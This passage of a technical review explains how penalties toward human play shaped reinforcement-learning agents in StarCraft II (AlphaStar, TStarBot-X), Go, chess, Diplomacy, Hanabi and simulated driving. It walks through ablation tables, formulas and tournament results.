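| League exploiter | after beating every player in the league in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

Vinyals and colleagues report that the learner processed about 50,000 steps per second. At that rate, 4 billion steps take about 22 hours, so a main exploiter was reset to the supervised agent about once a day or more often.

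Resetting an exploiter was worth the lost progress because its job is to find new weaknesses. Suppose a main exploiter finds that the Protoss main agent can't handle an early cannon rush. It specialises in cannon rushes, the league stores a copy, and the main agent trains against that copy until the weakness is gone. The exploiter's skills are now of little use, and it may have lost the ability to play anything else well. If it continued from its current weights, it would probably try another version of the same attack. A reset gives it back the whole range of human openings, so it can specialise in a different one. The survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) likewise gives diversity in the league as the purpose of the resets.

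A reset to the supervised agent's weights also restores all of its skills at once, including any that the KL penalty failed to preserve. The penalty acts only in situations the agent reaches, so an exploiter that has played only cannon rushes for a day may have forgotten how to manage a long game. Main agents couldn't be reset without losing what they had learned from earlier exploiters, and they had more reason to stay versatile because they faced many kinds of opponents.

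A new main exploiter starts at the level of a good amateur but has to find weaknesses in agents that eventually played at Grandmaster level. It would lose nearly every game at first and learn very little. DeepMind therefore let a main exploiter train against older copies of the main agents when it won fewer than 20% of its games against the current ones. The matchmaking favoured opponents of similar strength by giving each a weight of x(1 − x), where x is the exploiter's chance of winning. For example, an opponent it beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, compared with about 0.05 for one it beats 5% of the time.

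An agent can also start from a policy other than the supervised agent. Silver and colleagues describe a general version in which an agent can copy the weights of any fixed policy in the pool and change its opponents and loss weights at the same time. They expect this to steadily raise the pool's performance. Wang and colleagues start from the current main agent, which avoids the long training needed to improve from amateur level but doesn't bring back the variety of human play.

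### AlphaGo's human prior

DeepMind had already combined a human-like policy with a stronger learning method in AlphaGo, its earlier Go program, which Vinyals and colleagues cite as a forerunner of AlphaStar's training. AlphaGo's designers trained a network to predict human moves and used its probabilities as a prior, a starting guess about which moves to consider, in a look-ahead search. They found that this network worked better in the search than a stronger one trained further by reinforcement learning, presumably because humans consider a more varied set of good moves.

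The search resembles an anchor-first KL penalty more closely than one might expect. At each step it explores the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + k · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of exploring move a so far, P(a) is its probability in the human-like network, N(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries and k is a constant. A move's second term shrinks each time the search tries it, so the search keeps switching to other moves until the scores of the moves it uses are about equal. If they all equal c, and n(a) = N(a)/N is the share of tries that move a receives, then ignoring the 1 gives

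n(a) = λ P(a) / (c − Q(a)), with λ = k/√N

This is the optimum under the anchor-first KL penalty, where the anchor is the human prior and the policy is the share of tries each move gets. A move that humans rarely play therefore gets a few tries even when it looks bad, and many more if the results are good.

In AlphaGo, λ, the weight given to human habits, shrinks as the search gathers evidence about the position, from k/10 after 100 tries to k/100 after 10,000. AlphaStar had no such search, and its penalty acted on the network during training. The AlphaStar paper describes DeepMind as minimising the KL divergence "continually" and does not mention the penalty weakening over the 44 days.

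## What the human data contributed: the 2019 ablation and later tests

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind measured the value of the human data with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see how much each one contributed. They trained versions of AlphaStar with different amounts of human data and compared their strength. The setup was much smaller than the full league. All agents played Protoss against Protoss on one map, Kairos Junction. Only main agents took part, playing half their games against their current selves and half against earlier copies, mostly those they found hardest to beat. Reinforcement learning stopped after 10¹⁰ steps. At the speed DeepMind reports for its learner, that takes 56 hours, about 5% of the 44-day run.

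Each rating comes from 11,000 games against a fixed group of test agents. The group contained the validation agents, each trained to follow a hand-picked strategy, and 40 early Protoss agents from the full league. The table adds the scripted bots, rated on the same scale, and the win rate against the Elite bot predicted by the paper's rating formula.

| Agent or bot | Elo | Predicted win rate against the Elite bot |
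| --- | --- | --- |
| Bot that never acts | 0 | 18% |
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 | 24% |
| Very Easy bot | 418 | 39% |
| Elite bot | 603 | 50% |
| Supervised agent, no reinforcement learning | 936 | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning from the supervised agent's weights | 1,020 | 74% |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 | 88% |
| The same, with the KL penalty and z | 1,540 | 91% |

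The agent without human data started from random weights and finished above the bot that never acts but well below the Very Easy bot. The agent with all the human data is also the standard agent in DeepMind's other small experiments, where it has the same rating of 1,540.

### From ratings to win rates

The predicted win rates are clearly too close to 50%. A bot that never acts has almost no chance of winning, yet the formula gives it 18% against the Elite bot. The formula also gives the supervised agent a 70% chance of beating the Elite bot, but the agent won 87% of Protoss mirror games before fine-tuning and 96% after. The usual chess formula, which uses 10 in place of e, happens to predict 87%.

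The next table therefore gives both formulas for each addition of human data. The win rates are for the agent with the addition playing against the agent without it.

| Change | Elo gained | Win rate, paper's formula | Win rate, chess formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning from random weights | 787 | 88% | 99% |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | 84 | 55% | 62% |
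| KL penalty | 380 | 72% | 90% |
| Strategy statistic z | 140 | 59% | 69% |

The largest gain came from imitation. More surprisingly, 10¹⁰ steps of reinforcement learning added only 84 points when the agent merely started from the supervised agent's weights. Keeping the agent close to the supervised agent during those steps added another 380.

Other results from the same experiments give an idea of how much 380 points is. Adding both kinds of exploiter to the league raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a gain of 284. DeepMind also trained an agent with the penalty and z but only a tenth of the usual action limit, or about two actions every five seconds. It reached 1,145, still higher than the agent that had the usual limit but neither the penalty nor z.

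### Why did the penalty matter so much?

Vinyals and colleagues' explanation is that human data keeps a wide variety of strategies in use throughout training. Without the penalty, an agent may have become much better at beating itself while losing human strategies that it rarely used. It would then gain little against the test agents, which played in many different ways and had all learned from human data.

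The penalty may also have kept the policy from getting worse early in training. A supervised agent has learned to predict actions but not to estimate who is winning, so reinforcement learning can begin with an untrained value function. Wang and colleagues found that its noisy estimates made training unstable, so they updated only the value function for the first 50 training steps. A KL penalty would help similarly by pulling the policy back toward the supervised agent until the estimates improve.

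The ratings measure only strength, so they can't show which of these explanations is right. Removing the penalty after the first few hours would have been a useful test. If the agent had still reached about 1,400, early stability would have been the better explanation.

Human data did not prevent every kind of forgetting. DeepMind trained one agent with the penalty and z that played only against its current self. Its win rate against its most difficult earlier version averaged 46% over training, compared with 71% for the standard agent, which also trained against earlier copies. Their test ratings were almost the same, at 1,519 and 1,540, so an agent can forget how to beat its predecessors without losing much Elo.

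### What the ablation leaves open

Starting weights, the penalty and z can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations. DeepMind reported four, adding the components in a fixed order. An agent with the penalty but random starting weights would have been especially informative. The penalty would train this agent to imitate the supervised agent while playing its own games, so it might have learned human play without starting from it. If so, the starting weights would mainly make training faster.

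The order also affects how much z appears to contribute. If z and the penalty both preserve variety, whichever is added second will seem to add less. Together they added 520 points, but the split into 380 and 140 could have been quite different if DeepMind had added z first.

DeepMind reported a result for only one nonzero penalty weight. With a weight of zero, the rating is 1,020. With an extremely large weight, the agent can't move away from the supervised agent, so the rating should return to about 936. DeepMind's weight was between these extremes and gave 1,400. The best weight might give a much higher rating or almost the same one, and the results don't show how carefully a designer would have to choose it.

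The agent without human data trained for 10¹⁰ steps. At about 1,250 decisions per game, that is 8 million games, or 4 million different ones, since the learner used each stretch of play twice. This is too few to find a long plan by chance if each part of the plan is unlikely. The other agents had also been through an imitation stage that doesn't count toward the 10¹⁰ steps. In the later version of that stage by Mathieu and colleagues, imitation used 10 billion recorded moments, as many as the reinforcement learning steps here.

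Even the agent "without human data" benefited indirectly from replays, because DeepMind had chosen the parts of its network by how well they worked in imitation learning. A network designed for learning from scratch might have been different.

With 11,000 games per rating, chance in the test games adds a standard error of only about 10 points, unless an agent wins or loses nearly every game. But the paper gives a single rating for each version and doesn't report how much repeated training runs differ. The 84-point gain in particular could be larger or smaller in another run. It is also unclear how well these gains carry over to the other races, or to a full league in which exploiters supply some of the variety.

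### TStarBot-X: the same ingredients with less computing power

Han and colleagues used human data in the same three ways in their Zerg league, which learned at about 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed. They started from a supervised agent, gave the main agent z, and added a loss term that penalized divergence from the supervised agent. Even so, the main agent kept settling on an early attack with Zerglings or Roaches within a few days.

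Their main agent processed about 4 billion steps a week, less than half as many as each agent in DeepMind's ablation. The ablation didn't measure variety, so DeepMind's agents may also have been narrow at that stage.

The KL formulas show how an agent can converge on one strategy despite a human anchor. When the human policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, the agent plays an opening that humans use 1% of the time in more than 90% of its games once the opening's advantage over the alternative reaches ten times the penalty weight. An early attack that no opponent punishes can easily have such an advantage. To keep its other strategies, the agent probably needs opponents against which they are worth playing.

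AlphaStar's exploiters did that job, but they depended on computing power. After an exploiter was reset to the supervised agent's weights, one training period made it competitive again. Han and colleagues calculated that a period with the same number of steps would take them more than ten days. When they shortened the period, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened as the main agent improved. Their supervised agent was also weaker than AlphaStar's, losing some games to Platinum players, so each exploiter had to improve more to become competitive.

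### How Han and colleagues restored variety

The first remedy was to start some exploiters from specialised copies of the supervised agent. One copy had learned from games with Mutalisks, a flying unit, and another from worker rushes, in which a player attacks with workers at the start of the game.

These exploiters were also penalized more strongly for departing from their own copy than other agents were for departing from the ordinary supervised agent. A Mutalisk exploiter therefore stayed close to human Mutalisk play instead of the average of all human play. Using different copies kept different strategies in the league, even if no single agent used them all.

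A second change addressed weak exploiters by letting a new exploiter continue from an earlier one instead of always restarting from human play. The earlier exploiter had to win between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, with preference for the one closest to 50%. If none qualified, the new exploiter went back to its supervised starting point. The main agent therefore faced opponents strong enough for it to learn from but rarely strong enough to beat it every time.

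Han and colleagues also wrote six rules for the main agent, using the distillation method described earlier. One rule favours producing Overseers after the agent has seen Lurkers, because Lurkers attack from underground and Overseers can detect them. Such a response may come up only once among the thousands of decisions in a game, so an agent takes a long time to discover it. People wrote this knowledge in directly instead of leaving the agent to learn it from replays.

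The last remedy was the trust-region penalty toward the agent's own recent copy, which applied only during the first four minutes of a game. Han and colleagues justify it by arguing that a penalty toward a weak supervised agent held the main agent back. But adding a second penalty doesn't remove the first. When an agent stops changing, it is the same as its recent copy, so the new penalty is zero, and the reward and the human penalty balance at the same point as before. Steadier training more easily explains the faster improvement, unless the researchers also weakened the human penalty.

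They tested the remedies in week-long runs with their full computing power, adding them one after another:

| Addition | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Specialised and continuing exploiters | Exploiters used many more kinds of units; main agents became clearly stronger, the league as a whole only slightly |
| Hand-written rules | Slightly stronger; main agent produced the units and buildings in the rules more often |
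| Penalty toward the agent's recent copy | Much stronger, for both the main agents and the whole league |

These runs have the same weakness as DeepMind's ablation, since the gain from each addition may depend on the ones before it. They do show that more varied opponents can make the main agent stronger even when the league as a whole hardly improves.

After a 57-day run with all the remedies, the main agent also used more than one strategy. Without a z to follow, it built many Hydralisks, which can shoot at aircraft, against a Mutalisk exploiter, and more Overseers against Lurkers. When it played itself, it preferred Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers. It won 35 of 36 games against four human players, two from the Master league and two Grandmasters. The two Master players were playing Zerg instead of their usual races, so their 24 losses are weaker evidence of the agent's strength than its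 11–1 record against the Grandmasters.

### Was the lack of computing power to blame?

Han and colleagues also counted the units in AlphaStar's online games. In Zerg mirror games, AlphaStar built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens, apart from workers and the like. It used a few other units against Terran and Protoss. So a full-scale league with the human anchor also produced a narrow Zerg mirror strategy. The evidence is limited, since the final Zerg agent played only six mirror games on Battle.net and won five. Sticking to a few units may simply be a good way to play this matchup.

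Wang and colleagues' Terran agent provides converse evidence for the same point. Each of their learners processed about 800 steps per second, compared with 50,000 for AlphaStar. They kept the KL penalty and the rewards for following z, used no hand-written rules, and did not report that their agent collapsed into one early attack. In five-game test matches, it beat a Diamond player 5–0, a Master player 4–1, and two Grandmasters 3–2 and 5–0.

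Several differences could explain why Wang and colleagues had less trouble than the Tencent team. They started from a better supervised agent, which beat the Elite bot in 97% of games, compared with 90% for the Tencent team's agent. They also trained three main agents and started new exploiters from the current main agent. Terran mirror games may also reward more varied play. Because the projects differ in so many ways, comparing them doesn't show how much computing power an agent needs before a human anchor keeps it versatile.

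The small independent project in *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* directly compared its three ways of staying close to human play, but with far less training. All three agents played Protoss. The table gives each agent's average wins per 100 games across the three opposing races.

| Agent | Wins against the Medium bot | Lowest and highest by race | Wins against the Hard bot |
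| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised only | 20 | 17 to 25 | 2 |
| Imitation continued, no KL penalty | 50 | 21 to 83 | 15 |
| KL penalty, stored stretches | 56 | 39 to 68 | 9 |
| KL penalty, whole game | 64 | 54 to 72 | 4 |

The agent without a KL penalty had the most uneven results. It learned to build about ten Zealots (basic Protoss soldiers) and attack in waves as quickly as possible. This worked very well against Terran bots but poorly against Protoss bots. The agents with a penalty built up an economy, defended their bases and used flying units.

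The steadier results of the two agents with a penalty fit the idea that an anchor preserves a wider range of play, but the rush did better against the Hard bot. The comparison is also unfair because the agent without a penalty trained only against an Easy Zerg bot, while the other two faced a mix of Easy and Medium bots. Its training was unstable against anything harder. The limited opposition may explain its narrow strategy as much as the missing penalty does.

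### Learning from replays without playing

A different test of human data comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to improve using only recorded games. Mathieu and colleagues started from their behaviour-cloning agent and trained it on human replays with win/loss rewards, without letting it play new games to learn from. Each update had roughly this form:

π(a | s)/μ(a | s) × (value of next position − value of current position) × ∇ log π(a | s)

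Here a is the action a human took, π is the learner's policy and μ is the cloned estimate of human play. If the human's action led to a better position, training made that action more probable. The ratio at the front corrects for the fact that a human, not the learner, chose the action. The researchers capped this ratio at 1.

They compared two ways of estimating the value of a position. The first estimated how well the learner would do from there and was updated as the learner changed, which is the normal choice when an agent can play. The second estimated how well the human players did from such positions and was kept fixed.

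The win rate against the Elite bot rose at first with both methods. It then fell with the learner's own value function but stayed high with the humans' value function, reaching 93%, compared with 84% for plain cloning.

The researchers also tracked the capped ratio on the human data. Its average has a simple meaning, because

Σₐ μ(a) × min(π(a)/μ(a), 1) = Σₐ min(π(a), μ(a))

This is the probability that the two policies share. If humans train a worker 90% of the time and build a barracks 10% of the time, while the policy is evenly split, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. In Mathieu and colleagues' experiment, the ratio fell much faster and further with the learner's own value function, so the policy was drifting away from human play as its results got worse.

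A bad estimate can cause this kind of drift. Suppose the value function overrates positions with an early second base by 0.2, so training makes early expansion more likely. An agent that can play new games will try it, lose some games and correct the estimate. An offline agent has only human games, from which it must estimate the value of a policy that expands more often than humans do. Because each new estimate also depends partly on other estimates, the original error can grow and push the policy even further. If the value function is fixed to human results, the 0.2 error remains, but changes to the policy can't increase it.

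The human value function identified the eventual winner in only 72% of positions. Its advantage was that it predicted the outcomes of games between humans, which the replays contained.

Experiments with look-ahead search ended similarly. Search improved the agent when used only during games. When Mathieu and colleagues trained the policy on the moves search rated best, the policy quickly collapsed to a few actions with overestimated values. They then tried a more cautious version, using a fixed human value function and training a new policy on one round of search. Adding search to this new policy made it play worse. The human value function was therefore useful for one step of improvement from human play, but the second step led to positions where its estimates were less reliable.

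None of these agents had a KL penalty toward human play, so the results don't explain the 380-point gain in AlphaStar's ablation. AlphaStar could also test its estimates by playing, which removed the main cause of the offline failure. Its situation was closest to the offline one at the start of reinforcement learning, when the value function was still poor and a few bad updates could move the policy away from human play.

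The fixed value function also limits what an agent can discover, because it estimates how good a position is if humans play the rest of the game. If most players handle aircraft badly, positions that lead to aircraft will get low values, even if an agent could learn to fly them well. Mathieu and colleagues' best offline agent reached 1,578 Elo on their scale, where the Elite bot has 1,000, while the final AlphaStar reached 2,968. AlphaStar's rating is rough because it won practically every game, and its training used several orders of magnitude more computing power. AlphaStar could also practise a plan until it worked, which no offline agent can do.

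## 2021 to 2026: human anchors in Diplomacy, Hanabi and driving

AlphaStar's penalty toward human play was meant to help it win, whether or not the final agent played like a person. From 2021, researchers used the same kind of penalty to make agents that people could predict and work with. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues cite AlphaStar's penalty as an aid to exploration and diversity, and say that theirs is meant to approximate human play.

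*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains why agents need human data to cooperate with people. In a purely competitive two-player game, well-designed self-play approaches a safe equilibrium strategy. Self-play has no such guarantee in games that involve cooperation, even with unlimited computing power, because many conventions can work equally well and people use only a few of them. For example, agents that learned to talk to each other from scratch would almost certainly not speak English.

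A small example shows what an anchor can do here. Two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets a reward of 1 if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left, and 0 otherwise. Self-play is as likely to settle on the left as on the right. Now add a KL penalty with the policy first and a human anchor that keeps right 99% of the time. If the other driver keeps right with probability p, the best policy has

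odds of keeping right = 99 × exp((2p − 1)/λ)

When the other driver is undecided (p = 0.5), the exponential is 1, so even a tiny λ leads the pair to the right. Once both keep right, the penalty is only about 0.01 nats, because their behavior closely matches the anchor. But if the pair has already settled on the left, moving them takes a λ above about 0.12. An anchor can therefore determine which convention the pair adopts with almost no loss of reward, provided it is strong enough or applied early enough.

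### KL-regularised search

Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty while the agent was choosing a move, instead of during training. In chess and Go they needed no new algorithm, because the look-ahead search in AlphaGo already behaves like an anchor-first KL penalty toward the network that suggests moves. They used a network trained to imitate human moves for those suggestions and adjusted how strongly the search favoured them.

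For chess they used Maia, a set of networks, each trained on about 10 million online games by players in a narrow rating band. The networks trained on weaker players seem to outplay the players they imitate if they mostly pick the moves they predict as most likely, because averaging over many players removes individual mistakes. But the strongest network, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, is hundreds of Elo points weaker than those players.

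Adding a search of 50 simulated lines per move made the networks stronger and also better at predicting humans. With search, they won more than 85% of games against the network alone. The share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1900, from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated around 1100, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional games in Go. These gains are small but well above the standard error of about 0.1 points. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan further ahead, so a model that also plans predicts them better. When the anchor was too weak, accuracy fell below that of the network without search.

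Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, needed a different kind of search. A player who controls 18 centres wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack or defence, so players depend on each other even though only one can win. In the no-press version, they can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

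Because everybody moves at once, the search has to find orders that make sense given what the other six will probably do. Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, piKL-hedge, simulates the current turn many times:

1. A network cloned from humans proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. Each simulated player picks one of its sets at random, using its current probabilities.
3. A second network estimates how well each player would do from the resulting position.
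4. Each player updates Q(a), the average result that orders a would have had against the others' choices so far, and then its probabilities.

The update rule is

π(a) ∝ exp( (Q(a) + λ ln μ(a)) / (κ + λ) )

where μ is the human anchor and κ is a number that shrinks as the simulations continue. This is the familiar policy-first optimum, with an entropy bonus of weight κ that fades away. The agent finally plays according to its average policy over all the simulations.

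Suppose humans support a neighbour 20% of the time and hold their position the other 80%, and supporting the neighbour would raise the player's expected share of the final score by five percentage points. The agent then supports the neighbour 29% of the time with λ = 0.1, 97% of the time with λ = 0.01, and practically always with λ = 0.001.

Jacob and colleagues tested the search on 226 human games. With λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as the cloned network and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human orders about 6% better than a search with no anchor and scored about 5% higher. A weak anchor made the agent stronger, probably because it helped the search predict opponents who played like humans.

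They used the anchor-first order in chess and Go. For Diplomacy they used the policy-first order, which was easier to analyse, but they didn't find the exact form critical. The two orders differ most in how they treat actions that humans rarely take, and predicting the most likely move hardly tests that difference.

### Diplomacy agents that learned without people

In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues had already followed AlphaStar's sequence of imitation and self-play. They cloned a policy from more than 150,000 human games and used it to start reinforcement learning. Both the cloned and the final agents beat the rule-based programs of the time. But according to Bakhtin and colleagues, self-play made the agent play better among other self-play agents and worse among agents that imitated humans.

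Bakhtin and some of the same colleagues had built DORA, which learned Diplomacy starting from random play. It was superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full game, it did well with copies of itself but badly with anyone else. Two agents that had trained equally well but separately could each look very weak among copies of the other, as one would expect if they had settled on incompatible conventions.

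The 2022 agent, Diplodocus, keeps most of DORA's training method. In each self-play game, the program searches for an equilibrium on every turn, trains the policy network to propose the orders that the search chose, and trains the value network to predict what follows. The main change is a KL penalty in the search toward a fixed policy cloned from humans.

When Diplodocus simulates a turn, it draws a λ for each player at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so some simulated players stick closely to human habits and others mostly pursue their own score. Diplodocus itself plays the first turn with λ = 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more human, and later turns with λ = 0.0001. On those later turns, the anchor hardly limits its own moves and mainly shapes its predictions of the other players.

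An alternative is to train an agent to do as well as possible against the cloned policy, as Bakhtin and colleagues did with BRBot. But the clone blunders more often than people do, so BRBot learns to rely on mistakes that a person wouldn't make.

They compared the agents by putting each in a group with eight other programs and drawing the seven players for each game at random. An average player scores 14.3%.

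| Agent | How it used human data | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus (two versions) | fixed anchor throughout training | 28% and 29% |
| BRBot | trained against the cloned policy | 18% |
| DNVI | started from the cloned networks, no anchor | 15% |
| DORA | none in training | 13% |

Starting from human play added 2 points, and an anchor and its new search added another 13 or 14. Reinforcement learning also achieved much more with the penalty than without it in AlphaStar's ablation. But five of the eight other programs used the same search as Diplodocus, which probably gave Diplodocus an advantage in this group.

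Bakhtin and colleagues also tracked, during training, how well each agent's policy network predicted human moves. The predictions of DORA and DNVI got worse as training continued, even though DNVI had started as a clone of human players. Diplodocus improved its score and kept most of its accuracy in predicting human moves.

### The tournament against people

Four agents then played 50 games each in a tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had one agent and six humans under anonymous names. The humans knew one player was an agent but not which one. Bakhtin and colleagues paid them by the hour, since prizes for good results might have encouraged them to collude. In a game that ended without a winner, each player's score was the square of their supply centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts.

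| Player | Rank by Elo | Elo | Average score | Games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best human | 2 | 162 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants with at least five games. Each version used two λ values in training, and "High" and "Low" refer to the smaller one, which was 0.01 for High and 0.0001 for Low.

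The tournament gives good evidence that self-play without human data works poorly with people. The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is 14 points, almost three times its standard error. DORA was still close to an average participant, so its conventions weakened its play but left it competitive. The 4-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot is smaller than its standard error, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results don't settle whether Diplodocus is better than BRBot or the best humans. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

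Three expert players reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". Two found Diplodocus-High the most human-like. One of them also chose it as a partner, but the other ranked it last as a partner because it seemed "very much in it for itself".

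The experts' comments on DORA give examples of its unfamiliar conventions. In a game as Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. One expert thought it made no allowance for players who want revenge, and another noted that it attacked too many neighbours at once without accounting for the risk that they would turn against it. This may well be because DORA trained against copies of itself that did not take revenge, so it had no reason to learn to expect it.

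### How much penalty Hanabi needs

Hanabi is a cooperative card game. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and try to play the cards of each colour in order. A player can spend one of a limited number of hint tokens to tell a teammate which of their cards have a certain colour or number. Experienced players read more into a hint than its literal meaning, so a hint about a 1 may mean "play this now". The top score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores zero.

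Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, wanted test partners that play like people. They cloned policies from 147,621 online games, then trained them further by self-play with the loss

(1 − λ) × reinforcement learning loss + λ × KL(clone ‖ policy)

To see what the penalty did, they trained eight two-player agents from one clone for 20 billion steps each, varying only λ.

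| Penalty weight λ | Human moves predicted | Perfect games out of 5,000 | Games scoring zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 143 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 43% | 247 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 57% | 1,351 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 61% | 1,599 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 63% | 1,821 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 66% | 1,564 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 1,280 | 21 |
| 0.70 | 67% | 1,166 | 113 |

The clone predicted 67% of human moves and averaged 19.53 points when playing with a copy of itself. All eight agents averaged considerably more with copies of themselves, and the best average, 23.42, came at λ = 0.13. With a large λ, the agents sometimes lost all their lives and scored zero, as the clone often did.

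The agent without a penalty also never scored zero, but it played very differently from humans. Its average loss on human moves was 7.4 nats, so it typically gave the move a human chose a probability of about 0.06%, compared with about 63% for the clone. The KL divergence from the clone grew far larger at λ = 0 and 0.01 than at any other weight. At the highest weights, it rose during the first few updates, probably because the value function was still untrained, and then fell.

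The clone is also a useful test partner because it plays only by human conventions. It scored lower with the agents at λ = 0 and 0.01 than with a copy of itself, although both agents were better players than the clone. It scored higher with most of the other agents. Human-likeness changed most between λ = 0.01 and 0.08 and much less with further increases, as one would expect if a moderate anchor is enough to keep an agent playing by human conventions.

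Dizdarević and colleagues then paired agents with the finished test partners, which they call human proxies. In a three-player game with two proxies, a clone averaged 18.92 points, while an agent trained from that clone without a penalty averaged 6.93. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the penalty, because the unpenalised agent had not finished learning and averaged only 3.99 with copies of itself. They mention that other training settings avoided this low score.

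An anchor also needs good data. Dizdarević and colleagues released a small set of games for outside researchers, with 1,000 for training in each version of Hanabi. Their method used this set to produce a two-player agent that averaged 12.76 points with the proxies, compared with 2.12 for a clone trained on the same games. Off-belief learning, which uses no human games and trains agents not to rely on arbitrary conventions, did better than this anchored agent, averaging 21.04. Two proxies playing together averaged 22.76. The proxies are programs, and nobody has yet reported how well scores with them predict results with people.

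### Half an hour of human driving

The clearest evidence on how much human data an anchor needs comes from a June 2026 driving study, *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained cars in a simulator built from nine-second recordings of traffic. A car gets +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road. This reward doesn't discourage cutting in or driving as fast as possible.

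The human data comes from a test vehicle with an expert driver at the wheel. Cornelisse and colleagues cloned four anchors from 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of its driving. They then trained a new network by self-play with the loss

L = L_PPO + λ · average of KL(anchor ‖ policy), with λ = 0.075

PPO is a common reinforcement learning method. The average covers situations that the learner's own cars reach. As in Hanabi, the anchor comes first. Each run lasted 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics processor.

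The learner started from random weights, a combination missing from AlphaStar's ablation. In driving, at least, an anchor works without a cloned starting point.

In the main test, the policy drove one car through 10,000 new scenes while all other traffic repeated its recorded movements. A collision counted as the car's fault if the car was moving toward a vehicle in front of it. For comparison, Cornelisse and colleagues tested SMART, a model that learns mainly by imitation.

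| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Other collisions | Left the road | Reached the destination safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
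| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 5.4% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 2.8% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

An anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of an imitation model trained on 52 days of data. More data made no clear difference to at-fault collisions. The anchor drove poorly, completing only 37% of scenes safely, so self-play must have corrected most of its mistakes. The anchor apparently made self-play favor some of the many ways of driving that earn the full reward over others.

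The table also shows that with the 30-minute anchor, the car left the road more often and had more collisions that were not its fault, so the share of scenes it completed safely was practically the same as with no anchor. With the 10-minute anchor, that share was lower than with none. At-fault collisions fell to 1.4%, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, though neither change is certain given the margins of error. The 10-minute anchor's prediction loss on driving it had not seen was three times that of the 30-minute anchor, so the penalty was probably pulling the policy toward many wrong actions.

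The anchor had a larger effect on how serious the collisions were. It cut the share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, from 23% to 2%. The number of these collisions in 10,000 scenes fell from about 50 to one. The anchored cars also left more distance, gave way at junctions and took longer to arrive, averaging 64 time steps instead of 38.

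The 30 minutes of data trained only the anchor. The simulator also took its road maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or about 125 hours of traffic. This information is much cheaper to collect than good demonstrations, but training depended on it. A policy with the 30-minute anchor caused collisions in 14% of test scenes when it was trained on only 10 scenes.

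### Replayed traffic as a stand-in for people

Recorded cars don't react to other cars, so they never make room and can rear-end a car that brakes. This may explain why the anchored cars, which drive more slowly, had more collisions that were not their fault.

Replayed traffic also rewards imitation directly. The recorded cars left room for the human driver at each moment, so a policy that keeps to the human's path and pace is safe even if it ignores other traffic. The anchored car was on average 5.6 metres from the human's recorded position along the direction of travel, compared with 13.3 metres for the unanchored car. Some of the fall in collisions could come from staying closer to that position rather than from better coordination.

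A policy that does well against recorded traffic may not do well with drivers who respond to it. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against replayed traffic. These policies caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of replayed scenes, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when they drove with copies of themselves.

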